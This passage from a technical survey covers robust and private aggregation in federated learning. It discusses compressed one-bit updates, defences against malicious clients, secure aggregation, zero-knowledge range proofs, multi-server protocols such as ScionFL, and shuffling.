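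Zhu and Ling tested this with 50 honest clients and 20 attackers, who sent noise, reversed gradients or messages designed to cancel the honest ones. Each honest client sent a random tenth of its coordinates. BROADCAST did about as well as the same method without compression, while the geometric median with ordinary compression left large errors under the last two attacks. Their theorem does not cover this test, because it requires *q* to be at most 1/224 even in the most favourable case, and the test had *q* = 9. For the digit recogniser with 1,663,370 weights, QSGD would need about 19,300 levels to meet the condition.

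Later methods have weaker requirements. In *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (2022), Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues combined compressed gradient differences with robust aggregation, but clients occasionally have to send an uncompressed gradient. In *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (2023), Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues removed this requirement with Byz-DASHA-PAGE. They prove that compression affects how long training takes but not the error that remains, which depends on the share of attackers and how much honest clients' gradients differ.

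Attackers still make compression more costly. In the bound of Rammal and colleagues, the number of extra rounds is proportional to

*q* · (1/√G + √(*c*α)),

where G is the number of honest clients and *c* depends on the aggregation rule. With 100 honest clients and no attackers, the expression is 0.1*q*. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious and *c* = 1, it is 0.42*q*. More clients reduce the first term but not the second.

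These results fit QSGD better than two-value rounding with a fixed B, because the noise from that rounding does not shrink when a client sends a small difference instead of a whole gradient. But QSGD does not limit the size of malicious updates, so the aggregation rule has to provide all the protection against large ones.

*Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2025) reduces noise on the server instead. The server picks the same random coordinates for all clients, who send the values at those coordinates in full precision. Honest clients with the same update therefore send the same message, and attackers cannot vote on coordinates where honest clients are silent, as they can in TernaryVote. The server keeps a running average of each client's messages and applies a robust aggregation rule to these averages. In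 image-classification tests, this method was more robust than Byz-DASHA-PAGE.

A running average could also help with two-value rounding. If each new message has a weight of 1%, the standard deviation of an honest client's average falls from 0.01 to about 0.0007. The server could then distinguish an honest client's 0.001 from an attacker's constant −0.01. But the average would reveal the honest client's update almost exactly, and the running estimates in BROADCAST create the same privacy problem. Both methods require the server to recognise clients from round to round.

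### Hiding individual messages

Secure aggregation prevents the server from examining each client's update separately. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients round a coordinate to +B, −B and +B, encode these values as 1, 0 and 1, and do all arithmetic modulo 8.

| Client | Value | Secret numbers | Message |
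| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | +5, +3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −5, +6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −3, −6 | 0 |

Each message alone looks random, but their sum is 2, the number of clients that chose +B. The server can compute the average from this number without learning which clients chose +B.

The sum can reveal too much when there are few clients. If all ten hospitals in a round send +B, the server can work out every hospital's choice from the tally. A majority vote needs only the winning sign, but ordinary secure aggregation reveals the whole tally, as *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) points out. That paper presents a protocol for votes and names only one suitable earlier scheme, Hi-SAFE.

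Secure aggregation also needs more than one bit to send a one-bit value, because each masked value must have enough bits to represent the sum over all clients. With 10,000 clients, that takes about 14 bits per coordinate.

Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, so it requires quantisation, but current systems round so finely that this does almost nothing to limit what an update can contain. *DisAgg* (2026) reports negligible loss of accuracy when numbers wrap around at 2³² or more. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) also uses a limit of 2³², with a quantisation range of 2²² (about four million).

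Hiding the messages also prevents the server from enforcing the format. If client 3 in the example used −5 instead of 1, its message would be 2 instead of 0, and both look equally random. The attackers who defeated DP-SignFed by multiplying their signs by 5,000 relied on the server being unable to check the format.

### Proving that a hidden value is allowed

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its values are in range without revealing them. It first sends a commitment, which hides the values but prevents the client from changing them later. It then proves that the committed values satisfy certain equations and match its masked message.

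A one-bit value x is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when x(x − 1) = 0. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, combine these equations for all coordinates into one, using random multipliers that the client cannot know in advance. If even one coordinate is not 0 or 1, the combined equation almost certainly fails. With a million coordinates, the chance that a false claim passes this step is less than one in 10⁶⁹.

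A wider range needs a more complicated proof. To show that a whole number x lies between 0 and *t* − 1, the client proves that 4x(*t* − 1 − x) + 1 is a sum of three squares. For *t* = 4 and x = 1, this is 9, or 2² + 2² + 1². For x = 5, it is −39, which cannot be a sum of squares. For every coordinate, the client has to find the three numbers to square and prove that none of them is large enough to wrap around.

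The table gives resource use measured on a laptop for about a million coordinates. The one-bit test assumed 10,000 clients and the 16-bit test assumed 500, so the comparison is approximate.

| | One-bit values | 16-bit values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client computation | 72 seconds | 296 seconds |
| Client communication | 2.1 MB | 3.4 MB |
| Size of the values alone | 0.13 MB | 2.1 MB |

One-bit values make the proof about four times faster, but the client still sends 16 times as much data as the bits alone. On a phone, the computation took about three times as long.

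Bell and colleagues' method can also prove that exactly *k* of the bits are 1, with no extra overhead. If clients sent their positive and negative votes as separate lists of bits and always cast the same number of votes, this proof could enforce the limit on non-zero votes that TernaryVote needs.

In the simpler version of ACORN, the server abandons the round when a proof fails, so one malicious client could block training indefinitely. A second version removes the cheating clients, but needs more rounds of communication as the number of clients grows. In *Armadillo*, Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) reduced this to three rounds for any number of clients, but clients do about 1.6 times as much computation. Their settings assume that at most 5% of clients are malicious and at most 5% drop out. In slides on Armadillo, they identify proving a limit on each coordinate as the current bottleneck,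 a step that one-bit values simplify.

They describe their goal as *disruption resistance*, meaning that malicious clients can affect the result only by misreporting their inputs within the allowed range. For two-value rounding, this property restores the earlier limit of (B + |x|)/n on how far one client can shift the average, but an attacker can still send −B every time.

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tested limits on the norm of client updates, using a digit recogniser trained with 30 clients per round. One malicious client could make it read 7 as 1 by scaling up its update 30-fold in a single round, but a norm limit of 4 prevented this. When the attacker took part in every round, a limit of 1 still stopped the attack, with hardly any loss of accuracy on other digits. Norm limits were much less effective against backdoors for rare inputs, such as European-style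 7s, which few honest clients have in their data.

### ScionFL

Ben-Itzhak, Vargaftik and colleagues, in *ScionFL*, combine one-bit updates, secure aggregation and a defence that examines individual updates. They divide the work among several servers, three in their tests, and assume that the servers follow the protocol and do not all collude. A round works as follows:

1. Each client rounds every coordinate at random to one of two values, often after a rotation like the one described earlier.
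2. It splits each bit into random shares, one per server, so that all the servers together can recover the bit but any smaller group cannot.
3. The servers compute the average from their shares and reveal only the result.

The client and the servers generate most of the shares from common random seeds, so the client sends little more than one bit per coordinate. But the servers must exchange a lot of data, because adding up bits split this way requires multiplications across servers.

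Two approximations reduce this overhead. One replaces part of the calculation with its average value. With three servers, a bit of 0 then counts as −1.5 or 0.5, and a bit of 1 as −0.5 or 5.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average 0 and 1 respectively, so the estimate stays unbiased but becomes noisier. The other approximation multiplies the average bit by the average width of the clients' ranges, instead of multiplying each bit by the width of that client's range. Suppose one client sends 1 with a range of 0 to 0.01 and another sends 0 with a range of 0 to 0.03. The true average is 0.005, but the approximation gives 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Ben-Itzhak and colleagues found that the second approximation had little effect in simulations with rotated updates, but they have not proved that it is unbiased.

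With 500 clients per round training a small digit recogniser, these approximations cut the traffic between servers from 16.1 GB to 0.94 GB per round. Accuracy after 1,000 rounds was 98.7%, compared with 99.0% for exact, unprotected aggregation. For a larger image classifier with 40 clients per round, the servers still exchanged about 8 GB per round, or 64 TB over the 8,000 rounds of training, and accuracy fell by up to 3.1 points.

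The defence, ScionFL-Aura, works on the shares, so no server sees an individual update. It shrinks any update whose norm is more than three times the average norm. It then compares each update's direction with that of the overall average and discards the updates that differ most.

The test used the Min-Max attack, in which malicious clients move their update as far as they can while staying no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Of the 50 clients, 20% were malicious, and the server picked ten clients in each round. The attack lowered accuracy by up to 20% without the defence and by at most 7.7% or 10.7% with it, depending on the type of rounding. Rounding helped the defence because its noise pushed malicious updates past the detection threshold. An attacker that chose its bits directly, as in the tests of β-StoSign and TernaryVote,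 could avoid this noise.

ScionFL-Aura also seems vulnerable to a cruder attack. Each client reports its own range, and the defence computes the average norm and the reference direction from all updates, including malicious ones. If nine honest clients send updates with a norm of 1 and an attacker sends one with a norm of 1,000, the average is about 101, so the attacker may keep a norm of about 303, three times the average. The attacker's update also largely determines the reference direction, which makes the honest updates look like the outliers. A range fixed in advance would prevent this but make the norm check useless, as the earlier comparison with norm clipping showed.

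Researchers disagree about whether using several independent servers is realistic. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo argue that a company can rarely keep its own servers isolated from one another, and that outside servers add cost and risk. Ben-Itzhak and colleagues reply that a single dishonest server can extract clients' data despite secure aggregation, because it chooses the clients and controls everything they receive. A draft internet specification, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), also uses several servers. It keeps individual data hidden as long as one server is honest, and lets the servers detect invalid inputs.

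### Shuffling the bits

A shuffler is a simpler way to hide who sent what. It collects the clients' messages, mixes them and passes them on without names. Mixing whole updates is not enough, because a server that knows something about a client's data may recognise its update. Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi (2024), in *Protection against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, therefore split each number into bits before shuffling to stop source inference, in which the server tries to work out which client holds a particular record.

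Their code represents a number between −1 and 1 by the share of 1s in a list of *r* bits. With *r* = 10, a client whose value is 0.2 sends six 1s, and a client whose value is −0.4 sends three. After shuffling, the server receives 20 bits, nine of them 1s, and calculates an average of 2 × 9/20 − 1 = −0.1. It learns nothing more from their order. With *r* = 1, the code is the same as two-value rounding with B = 1, so shuffling one-bit messages separately for each coordinate would also reveal only the totals.

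To save bandwidth, they use this code for the first few decimal places of each number and round the remainder to one bit. With ten clients and a digit recogniser, source inference was right 14.7% of the time, compared with 44.5% without the defence and 10% for guessing. The model's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 98.1%. But each client sent 1,000 bits for each of 421,642 weights, or about 53 MB, more than 30 times the size of a full-precision update. One-bit rounding would avoid this increase but add much more noise.

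The method adds no noise to the totals, so it does not provide differential privacy. Clients also have to trust the shuffler, and the shuffler has to check that each client sends the right number of bits. Without this check, a malicious client could send thousands of extra 1s, and the server could not tell which bits to remove.
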